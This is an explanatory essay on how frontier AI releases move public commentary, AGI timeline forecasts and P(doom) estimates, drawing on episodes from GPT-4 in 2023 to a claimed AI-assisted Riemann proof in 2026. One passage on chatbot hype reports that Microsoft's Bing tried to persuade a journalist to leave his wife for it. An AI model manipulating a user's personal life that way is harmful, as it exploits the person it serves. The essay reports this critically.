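# How AI model releases move public commentary, AGI forecasts and estimates of existential risk

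## What do "AGI timeline" and "P(doom)" mean, and who produces the numbers?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable when its developer releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few rivals release such models in quick succession, and each release prompts commentary from journalists, investors, researchers and the companies' own executives. These commentators often cite two numbers. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

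The first week of September 2026 is a small example of the pattern. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI. A columnist for Mint watched people on Instagram treat Fable 5.1 like a moon landing and then, 48 hours later, call Astra the watershed. By the 6th, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said on X that AGI had arrived. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). The Straits Times reported both statements in one story, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* (2026), though Huang was reacting to Astra and Pachocki was writing about the pace of the whole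 field.

### AGI timelines

People who argue about whether AGI has arrived are often arguing about the definition. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, describes AGI as AI that can meet or surpass human performance across nearly all tasks, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing. The Straits Times took Huang's post to mean AI more capable than humans. Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Huang had also made the announcement before, as TechRadar noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* (2026). Anyone who writes a forecast question has to choose a definition, so two forecasts with dates ten years apart may differ only in how they define AGI.

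Forecasters usually boil a timeline down to a median: the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A median is compact, and it throws away most of what the forecaster believes. Here are two invented forecasters who would both answer "the end of 2035":

| AGI arrives | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before 2030 | 5% | 25% |
| 2030–2035 | 45% | 25% |
| 2036–2060 | 45% | 20% |
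| after 2060, or never | 5% | 30% |

B assigns five times the probability that A does to AGI arriving before 2030, and six times the probability to it arriving very late or never. These are quite different views for somebody deciding how urgently to prepare.

The shape of the distribution also determines how far the median moves after an update (a change in a stated probability or date after new information). Suppose an impressive release leads B to move five percentage points from the bottom row of the table to the top. If B spreads the probability evenly within each row, the median moves a little over a year earlier, to late 2034. If a disappointing release instead leads B to move five points the other way, the median moves more than six years later, to 2042, because B assigns so little probability to each year after 2035. The second update would look five times as big in a headline reporting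 only the median, even though both updates move five percentage points.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts of AGI's arrival and human extinction can't be checked this way, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once and nobody would be alive after extinction to score the forecasts.

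### P(doom)

P(doom) is even less consistently defined, because people disagree about the event, the deadline and the assumptions. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists four possible meanings and says there are about ten more. Two are the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years and the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years. The other two are the probability that we die shortly after AGI is built, assuming it is built, and the same probability for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

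A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance by 2100. Once AGI exists, they see a 20% chance that it soon kills everyone, and another 30% chance that people survive but soon permanently lose control of their future.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction, given AGI | (stated directly) | 20% |
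| Extinction within ten years | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.3) | 45% |

Any of the four answers could appear in print as this person's P(doom), but the same news can change one without changing the others. If the person sees a strong new model and decides that AGI within ten years is 70% likely, but changes no other assumption, their probability of extinction within ten years rises from 10% to 14% and the other three rows stay the same. When a journalist reports that someone's P(doom) rose after a release, that person may therefore only have shortened their AGI timeline.

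Even people who know the field misunderstand each other because some use P(doom) to mean extinction and others use it to mean loss of control. A commenter under King's post imagined two people who both think loss of control is very likely and extinction is unlikely. Alice gives her P(doom) as 90%, meaning loss of control, and Bob gives his as 5%, meaning extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humanity will probably stay in charge.

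A person's P(doom) can also depend on whether they adjust it for other people's opinions. Morris notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has given 10%, 20% and even 50% in interviews. Such an adjustment could explain the spread even if he hasn't changed his mind. In 2024, Hinton said his independent impression was above 50%, but that he arrived at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others.

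The earliest known use of "P(doom)" seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning under uncertainty, many of whom took up AI risk early. The term spread from there among AI researchers, and "What's your p(doom)?" and "What are your timelines?" became small talk at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2023, after OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and warnings about AI's dangers from Hinton and other prominent scientists, Fast Company, Australia's ABC and The New York Times explained the term to general readers.

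King thought this wider circulation was a mistake. He argued that explicit probabilities look odd to most people, and that attaching one to a claim that also looks odd makes both easier to dismiss. He advised naming the exact event when talking to someone who understands probability, and using ordinary language such as "it's risky" with a general audience. People kept using the term anyway. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observed that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it like the odds that a plane they are about to board will crash. King had worried that people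 would dismiss such numbers, but many took Hubinger's at face value. Others did dismiss it, as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

### Where the numbers come from

Published timelines and risk estimates come from forecasting platforms, expert surveys, recruited panels, modelling groups and individuals speaking for themselves. Normally, only the platforms and the individuals can update their estimates within days of a model release.

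Metaculus is the forecasting platform that people cite most often for AGI dates. Anyone can open an account. Each question has written criteria for how it will be resolved, and participants enter a probability or, for a date, a whole distribution, which they can revise at any time. The platform publishes a running community median, the middle forecast of all participants. Because the series is continuous, readers can compare the days before and after a release, but changes are hard to interpret. Participants select themselves and many never revise their old forecasts, so the median can shift when newcomers join even if nobody has changed their mind. A daily series also cannot cleanly separate the effects of Fable 5.1 and Astra, which came out two days apart.

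Expert surveys reach people who wouldn't use forecasting sites. In 2016, the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences about dates and risks, randomly assigning them different questions and wordings. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2 and the first two versions of Claude came out between the last two rounds, and there was a great deal of public argument about them. A survey like this can show that opinion in the field moved over a year, but not which model moved it or whether any model did. The respondents also differ from round to round, which adds noise.

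The Forecasting Research Institute recruits panels of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and asks them for reasons as well as numbers. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants spent months arguing in teams and could revise their answers. When the same people answer a question twice, any difference is a real change of mind. Open platforms and fresh surveys can't guarantee this, because their respondents may differ each time. But the organisers set the dates of the rounds, so a panel would show the effect of a single release only if one round happened to close just before it and another opened just after.

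Modelling groups such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project base their forecasts on measured trends. They typically take a quantity such as the computing power used in training, or the length of task an AI model can complete unaided, and assign probability distributions to how fast it will grow and how much of it AGI would require. They then run the calculation thousands of times to get a spread of dates. A new AI model adds one data point to the trend. The modellers could in principle isolate its effect easily by rerunning the forecast without that point, but they tend to publish every few months and revise the forecasting model's structure at the same time, so readers see only the combined change.

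Individuals are the quickest source and the least systematic. Brockman and Huang gave their verdicts on Astra within days. Some personal statements explain their reasoning in detail. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI should need less time to get from expert level to beyond the top geniuses than it took to reach expert level, as happened in chess and Go. It then lists what could slow this down, such as shortages of computing power. But nobody asks these people the same question on a fixed schedule. They speak when something strikes them, when an interviewer asks, or when they have a product to sell, so there is often no earlier number on the same question to compare with the new one. Collecting such statements after a release will turn up many people who were impressed or alarmed and few who were indifferent, because indifferent people tend not to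 comment.

### Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy

Writers on AI often describe the public debate as hype versus doom. Hype is commentary that claims greater abilities or benefits for a model than the evidence supports. Doom commentary presents a model as a sign of approaching catastrophe, and it may be right.

Morris offers a finer sorting of American discourse, along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker takes AI to be. Effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks it works, in accuracy, in reliability and by comparison with people. Trajectory is speed, and it covers how fast the technology improves, how fast people and firms adopt it, and how fast the effects reach the rest of life. Four common narratives fall out of the combinations:

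| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | An example Morris gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hype | positive | strong | fast | Marc Andreessen, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, "AI as Normal Technology" |

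Hype and Doom differ only in whether they treat AI as good or bad. People in both camps think AI is already powerful and improving fast, so they agree that a new frontier model matters a great deal. The usual framing leaves out Denial, the view that the technology hardly works and does harm anyway, and Normalcy, the view that it works fairly well and will spread over decades, as electricity did. Normalcy also appeared in the first week of September, when Shagun Ohri, who runs an AI infrastructure company, told Mint that her firm responds to each release by asking what became materially better and whether it improves their job.

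The omission also affects the numbers. An AGI timeline expresses a view about only the technical part of trajectory, while P(doom) combines all three dimensions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI is a meaningfully defined goal. People who share this doubt have little reason to enter a date for AGI on a forecasting platform, so the published medians probably under-represent them.

Morris's scheme has limits. She illustrates each narrative with books and essays she chose herself and does not measure how common any narrative is. She also treats all four as exaggerations. She objects to Doom partly because it may lead the public to overestimate extremely low-probability events, but people with a high P(doom) dispute that the probability is low. The labels also fit statements better than they fit people. Morris files Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" under Hype, but under Doom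 she lists him among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also appears under both labels.

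## What happens to public commentary when a new model is released?

If commentary swings with releases, the balance between Morris's four narratives (Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy) should shift after a launch and shift again within a few months. Excited or frightened reactions on launch day are weak evidence of a swing, since some people are always excited or frightened about AI.

### Before the launch

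People start arguing about a model before they can use it. Axios, in *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026), traced how rumours about Fable 5.1 and Astra spread on X. "Leo", a leaker with more than 34,000 followers and a good track record, posts a clue. Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to over 130,000 people, repeats it, and then writers, investors and company founders add their own guesses. Others specialise, such as Tibor Blaho, who looks for traces of unreleased features by reverse engineering.

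Some of the rumours were well founded. People noticed signs that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts, and guessed its name correctly. Other rumours had less evidence behind them. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, speculated that Anthropic had already trained a Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. After an OpenAI employee posted about the company's coding tool, some people used numerology to predict when Astra would launch. Executives join in too. The day before GPT-5 came out, Sam Altman posted a picture of the Death Star.

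People are already excited in the week before a big launch, so a simple before-and-after comparison of commentary is unreliable. The excitement also raises expectations, so people can see a new model as a failure even when it is better than the last one.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. In an open letter dated the same day, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in Time that the letter asked for far too little. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter's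 talk of powerful digital minds was itself hype and drew attention away from harms AI companies were already causing.

Two months after the letter, alarm had grown. Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and on 30 May Altman and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Max Read, a journalist who follows online talk about AI in his newsletter, recalled in March 2025 that the loudest commentators of 2023 had predicted both near-term chaos and the transformation of society. A backlash came later, when the transformation did not arrive on schedule and many of the AI products people encountered turned out to be bad. People who admitted to using AI drew intense criticism, especially in creative fields.

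On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. François Chollet, who had created one of the puzzle tests it did well on, called the result a surprising and important jump, but said in the same post that he didn't think o3 was AGI. On 22 December, Yudkowsky told his followers to imagine how they would have felt if an AI had just proved the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He said they would get that news sooner or later, so they might as well feel that way now. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

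By early March, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein was telling readers who thought AGI wasn't coming to question that belief. Read called such columns a backlash to the backlash. He had noticed more pushback against AI's harsher critics, though he admitted this was anecdotal and wouldn't yet call it a new hype cycle. o3 could not have started this shift, because the technology columnist Casey Newton had published "The phony comforts of AI skepticism" at the beginning of December, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

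GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Altman said that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert. Two days later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Many ordinary users were instead angry that OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they liked. OpenAI soon gave it back to paying subscribers.

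In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. In the same month Hinton and many other public figures signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. GPT-5's release had not led them to think the danger had receded.

A columnist for UnHerd, a British opinion site, later wrote that confidence in AI had "plummeted" during 2025. The columnist mostly blamed businesses' disappointing results from 18 months of pilot projects, but said GPT-5 had also hurt confidence.

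### Claude Code, Mythos and the September launches

By February 2026 confidence had returned, though no single launch had restored it. Read, in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* (2026), gave some credit to strong test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to Moltbook, a social network for bots, but more to the spread of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic tools that can carry out multi-step jobs, such as building an app, with little supervision. Cowork was a few weeks old, but Claude Code had been available for about a year. Read, who had almost no coding experience, was charmed by Claude Code and used it to build a widget for his newsletter that he estimated would save him ten minutes a week.

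On 10 February Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening", which compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid closed offices around the world. By X's count, it got about 75 million views. The same week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the world was in peril, which got over 13 million views. The UnHerd columnist wrote that "Doom is back" and suspected that much of the excitement was either paid for or contagious. Shumer's essay, Read thought, contained almost nothing that people hadn't been posting for a year, and had appeared when people on X wanted a scary essay about AI.

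Two months later, in April, Anthropic gave people something more specific to fear when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave only selected organisations access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A company that says its product is too dangerous for general release is both boasting and warning, so people inclined to either hype or doom can repeat the claim unchanged. Anthropic released the next models in the line, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. It later had to pull them under government directives, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

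In the first week of September, when Fable 5.1 and Astra came out, Huang announced AGI on the same day that Pachocki called for caution. Some people had mixed reactions. Srijan A, a 29-year-old software developer in Bengaluru, told Mint that a job he would once have planned for five engineers over six months might now need one or two people. He found this exciting but also spoke of disbelief and sadness, so a reporter could have presented him as an example of either hype or doom by quoting him selectively.

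Coverage was still split two months later. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Gangwar's report for the gadget site Android Authority led with gains in coding and robotics and a lower price. A TechCrunch story, relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), discussed the launch alongside worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

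OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google with Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Three leading companies had now released frontier models in ten days, but none of the releases set off a great burst of commentary. All three companies advertised lower costs. Anthropic also mentioned in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, a claim that would have drawn great attention not long before. On 26 November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly digest of AI news, described OpenAI's release as lost among everything else. He found a small amount of very warm praise for Neon.

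### The Riemann Hypothesis

Public attention had turned to a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his personal website saying that he and Claude had proved it. There were no teasers beforehand, and he didn't announce the note on social media, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

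The proof itself was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The volunteers had to rule out several ways in which a program might appear to prove the hypothesis without doing so:

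- Alpöge might have proved some other statement. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.
- The code might not run as claimed. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
- The checking software might have a bug. Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the file. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.
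- The source code might contain something malicious that interfered with the check. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert export, which such code couldn't reach.

Others repeated the work, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a detailed log. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), published on a Russian technology site, reported that a repeat check with Lean's standard software was still running on 22 November, but that none of the completed checks had found an error. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

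The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalised version, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's log covers both versions, but not the even wider classes to which Alpöge hopes to extend the method. The evidence for Claude's contribution is Alpöge's own account, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of it. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that his summary of the parts Claude worked out might make no sense.

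In *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted on 4 December that the proof was formally verified and called the moment one of enormous historic significance. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but it announced no award and expects that reaching a human understanding of the proof will be arduous. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which may already have made that task easier.

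The proof followed half a year of AI results in mathematics, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) traced back to May. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it announced over 700 further results. Commentators had already played down such claims. In August, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Scientific American, 2026) reported that the Riemann Hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Claude had been asked to attack the hypothesis and had produced a smaller result about prime numbers. The correction was fair at the time but proved a very poor guide to the next few months.

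Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had thought he would never live to see quasi-Riemann, the weaker result that OpenAI announced in October. He told Hindustan Times, in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), that the new result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Yudkowsky had told people two years earlier to feel the shock in advance. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade, but he feared that the process that made it could go further. Understanding AI, by contrast, suggested that ability in mathematics and coding may not carry over to much else, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding.

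Two other critics objected to how the proof was produced, though neither said that AI was incapable of producing one. The Association for Human Mathematics, in *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that nobody understood the proof or could take responsibility for it, and called for democratic oversight of AI companies. It added that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, a point that the Lean and Mathlib communities answered about three hours later. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), compared the achievement to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

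### Counting posts and articles

Quotations can show that a reaction existed, but not how common it was. For that somebody has to count, and few people have.

Zach Perkel, who works at the AI firm Fractal, analysed 24,910 posts that reached the top ten on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, between 1 January 2019 and 15 August 2025. Gizmodo reported his results in *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025). The clearest change was in the number of top-ten posts about AI, which rose from 39 in the first quarter of 2019 to 89 in the last quarter of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that quarter, and the number nearly doubled to 174 in the next. It was 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025 alone.

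Perkel also sorted the AI posts by sentiment. The launches in the table are only some of those in each period.

| 2025 | AI posts that were negative | Some launches in the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | 27% | DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 |
| April–June | 36% | o3 (public release), Claude 4 |
| 1 July–15 August | 42% | Grok 4, GPT-5 |

Disappointment with GPT-5 is unlikely to explain the rise to 42% in the last row, because GPT-5 was out for only the last nine of the period's 46 days. If AI posts appeared at an even rate and 36% of those before the launch were negative, as in the previous quarter, two-thirds of the posts in the last nine days would have had to be negative to bring the total up to 42%. The six-point rise could also be chance, since with a few hundred posts in each period the standard error of the difference is about four points. The whole climb from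 27% is less likely to be noise, but most of it came before GPT-5 was released.

A more basic problem with using these figures to study hype and doom is that a post calling AI useless and a post calling it lethal would presumably both count as negative, though Morris would put the first under Denial and the second under Doom. Gizmodo didn't explain how Perkel classified the posts, so it is unclear whether he scored headlines or whole articles.

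*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, found that news coverage of AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch and that journalists associated AI more closely with dangers and risks. The study collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. It analysed more than 49,000 sentences with frame semantics, a method that identifies what kind of situation a sentence describes and who plays which part in it.

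This is good evidence that tone changed along with volume at least once, but it doesn't show which release caused the change. The second six months included GPT-4, the first version of Claude, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and, at the very end, the extinction statement. ChatGPT's launch was also unusual because it introduced many people to the technology. Frontier models now arrive weeks or days apart, so a study of their effects would need daily counts from a fixed set of sources, with hype, doom and denial coded separately.

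### Is there really a swing?

A sceptic could say that hype and doom are always both present and that observers remember whichever was louder. The episodes give this view a lot of support. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and the pause letter carry the same date in March 2023, so that month had both. In February 2026, Read described optimism "matched by a creeping sense of dread".

Faulty memory can't explain everything, because Read wrote both of his accounts at the time. In March 2025 he declined to say that a new hype cycle had begun, and eleven months later he thought one had reached its climax. The UnHerd columnist, who is far more hostile to AI companies, described a similar fall and recovery. Their agreement is evidence, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both of them were watching X in the week of Shumer's essay.

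The reports are easier to reconcile if hype and doom mostly rise and fall together, and alternate with doubt about whether AI works. UnHerd's columnist reported in a single column that both confidence and doom had returned. The 2023 backlash came when the products disappointed, and in 2025 people complained that GPT-5 was underwhelming. After the Riemann proof, when AI's ability was hard to deny, even hostile critics argued about understanding, power and responsibility. In Morris's terms, opinion seems to move more along effectiveness than along valence. The October 2025 call for a ban suggests that committed people are an exception, since they kept warning of superintelligence while others were losing interest.

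It is less clear that releases drive the movement. The public couldn't use o3 until April 2025, four months after people began arguing about it, and Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude. Claude Code drew wide attention about a year after Anthropic first offered it. In each case people reacted to a demonstration or to their own experience with a tool, so it would have been wrong to measure the reaction from the release date. The list of episodes also includes only those that drew a lot of commentary. It would have left out GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and nobody has checked how many other frontier releases drew as little.

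## Why does the commentary swing toward both hype and doom?

If hype and doom mostly rise together and then give way to doubt, there are two questions to answer. The first is why AI impresses people in some months and bores or irritates them in others. The second is why so many people go to one extreme or the other in the months when it impresses them. Most proposed explanations work much better for one question than for the other.

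### Judging a model against expectations

People tend to judge a new model against their expectations, which come from leaks, teasers and the pace of earlier progress. For example, if each release gains ten points on some scale of ability, the same gain will disappoint people when rumours have led them to expect twenty and shock them when they expected five. Commentary can therefore swing wildly while the technology improves at a steady rate.

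GPT-5 fits this explanation well, since it was heavily teased and then let many people down. ChatGPT, the opposite case, also fits. When it came out in November 2022, few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI or had reason to expect much from it. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, points out that large language models had existed before then without getting much press attention.

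People rarely write down their expectations before a release, so a commentator can explain any reaction by inferring the expectations from it. The commentator can conclude from disappointment that expectations were high, or say that few people got excited about the three frontier releases of November 2026 because everyone had expected roughly what they got. Many complaints about GPT-5 also came from users who were angry at losing GPT-4o, and had little to do with how capable they had expected GPT-5 to be. A fair test of whether expectations explain reactions would need forecasts of a model's abilities made before its launch.

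Even then, the explanation would cover only the timing. A model that beats expectations might make hopeful people more hopeful and fearful people more fearful, but this doesn't explain why there are so many of both.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The hype cycle, a popular chart, applies the same idea over several years. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew it in 1995. In her chart, expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drop into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and then climb gradually to a plateau, where people use the technology productively. Fenn took inspiration for the names from *The Pilgrim's Progress*. She made the shape by joining a bell curve for enthusiasm to an S-curve for how well the technology performs.

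Gartner has produced more than 100 versions of its hype cycle, covering nearly 2,000 technologies, and executives use them to decide when to invest. In *Hype, not noise*, Pollock and Williams see such tools as part of a wider change in which hype has gone from a nuisance to something that businesses organise and calculate.

The curve has no unit on its vertical axis, though it looks like a graph of data. Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement after looking at forecasts, talking to clients and sometimes checking Google Trends, and they debate the placement with colleagues. Vendors and investors act on the published positions, so if money leaves a technology that Gartner has placed just past the peak, the chart may have helped to cause the trough.

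Researchers have found little support for the curve as a general law. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looks for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and finds mismatches with Gartner's reports. It considers peaks, disappointments and recoveries worth studying, though not necessarily with this model. An earlier draft of Bareis's *Ask Me Anything!* cites the criticism that the hype cycle is a "folk theory" with no empirical basis. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) takes a more cautious approach, working towards a theory by comparing cases, including internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors.

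The curve fits AI commentary badly. It has one peak and one trough, but excitement about AI rose in 2023, early 2025 and early 2026, and slumped before each of the last two rises. Redrawing the curve after every reversal doesn't help predict the next one, even though a separate curve for each model or tool could fit past events better. The curve also has a single line for expectations, so it can't show people who expect a great deal from AI and also dread it.

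### Promises as a resource

A model can disappoint people only if they expected more from it, and sociologists have studied why innovators raise such expectations. Their field takes its name from papers such as *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006). It treats promises as a resource that innovators can use to get money, staff and allies. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody has demonstrated its value but investors have to keep paying.

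In 1993 Harro van Lente described a repeating cycle in which promises create obligations. An innovator makes a broad promise, and interested investors, customers and regulators turn it into specific requirements, then check progress against them. An innovator who meets the requirements gains support and often makes a larger promise. One who falls short has to explain why, revise the promise or lose supporters.

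A company that has raised billions by promising AGI can't easily describe its next frontier model as a modest improvement, and its backers will judge the release by that promise. Hendrix (2026) argues in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the trillions invested in AI both require hype and cause it to compound.

Frightening claims can also attract allies. In February 2023 Altman called the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Hope may appeal to investors, while fear may bring in governments and researchers who want to make the project safe. Other technologies have also been presented as both promising and dangerous. Selin (2006) described nanotechnology as saturated with promises and threats from the start, including the fear that self-copying machines would turn everything into "grey goo". Writing about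 biotechnology, Nik Brown described people buffeted between hype and disappointment, "awe and loathing".

Bareis applies these ideas to chatbots in the most detail. His study covers November 2022 to August 2024 and draws on the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; public statements by 17 prominent figures, including Altman, Musk, Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and 86 New York Times articles. He read them for metaphors, stories and theatrical touches, and found four themes that built on one another.

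The first theme was that companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page invited people to "Ask me anything", though ChatGPT could not search for information at the time and often made things up. The second was the uncanny chatbot, above all Microsoft's Bing, which tried to persuade the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife for it. The third was a battle between technology giants, and the last was a choice between apocalypse and salvation. According to Bareis, the frenzy peaked with the pause letter of March 2023.

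Bareis's study shows well how hopeful and frightening stories fed each other, but it is weaker evidence about motives. He defines hype as opportunistic and exaggerated, and describes its promoters as people who don't care whether their claims are true. Websites and interviews can't establish that. The description is especially doubtful for Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who were warning about AI rather than selling a chatbot. Whether a claim seems exaggerated also depends on when someone judges it. Bareis writes that language models are not designed for logic, but if Alpöge's account is right, Claude has since contributed to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

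Promotion alone can't have made ChatGPT a success. Meta, a far larger company than OpenAI, had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, three months earlier. Both chatbots gave wrong answers, but BlenderBot flopped while ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023. Bareis partly credits the chat format, which encourages people to imagine a playful companion, but BlenderBot had the same format.

This explanation also doesn't account for the timing, since AI companies always need money. Researchers in this area distinguish between expectations of a particular product, which can change quickly, and expectations of a whole field and its place in society, which last longer. This distinction could help explain why GPT-5 disappointed so many people without ending investment in AI or calls to ban superintelligence.

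### What editors and feeds select

Journalists and social media users choose which claims to repeat. If they prefer extreme claims, most of what the public sees may be extreme even if most people's opinions are not.

Suppose 100 people each post about a new model. Ten are ecstatic, ten are terrified and 80 have measured opinions. If each extreme post gets ten times as many views as each measured one, the 20 extreme posts get 200 of every 280 views, so 71% of what people see is hype or doom. Both extremes gain attention together, as they mostly have in the episodes since 2023.

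Some evidence suggests that the press selects in this way. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a Reuters Institute study of British coverage, in which more than half of the articles about AI focused on new industry products and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. An article about a new product needs a reason why the product matters, and the company will readily supply one. In Bareis's material, the Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race".

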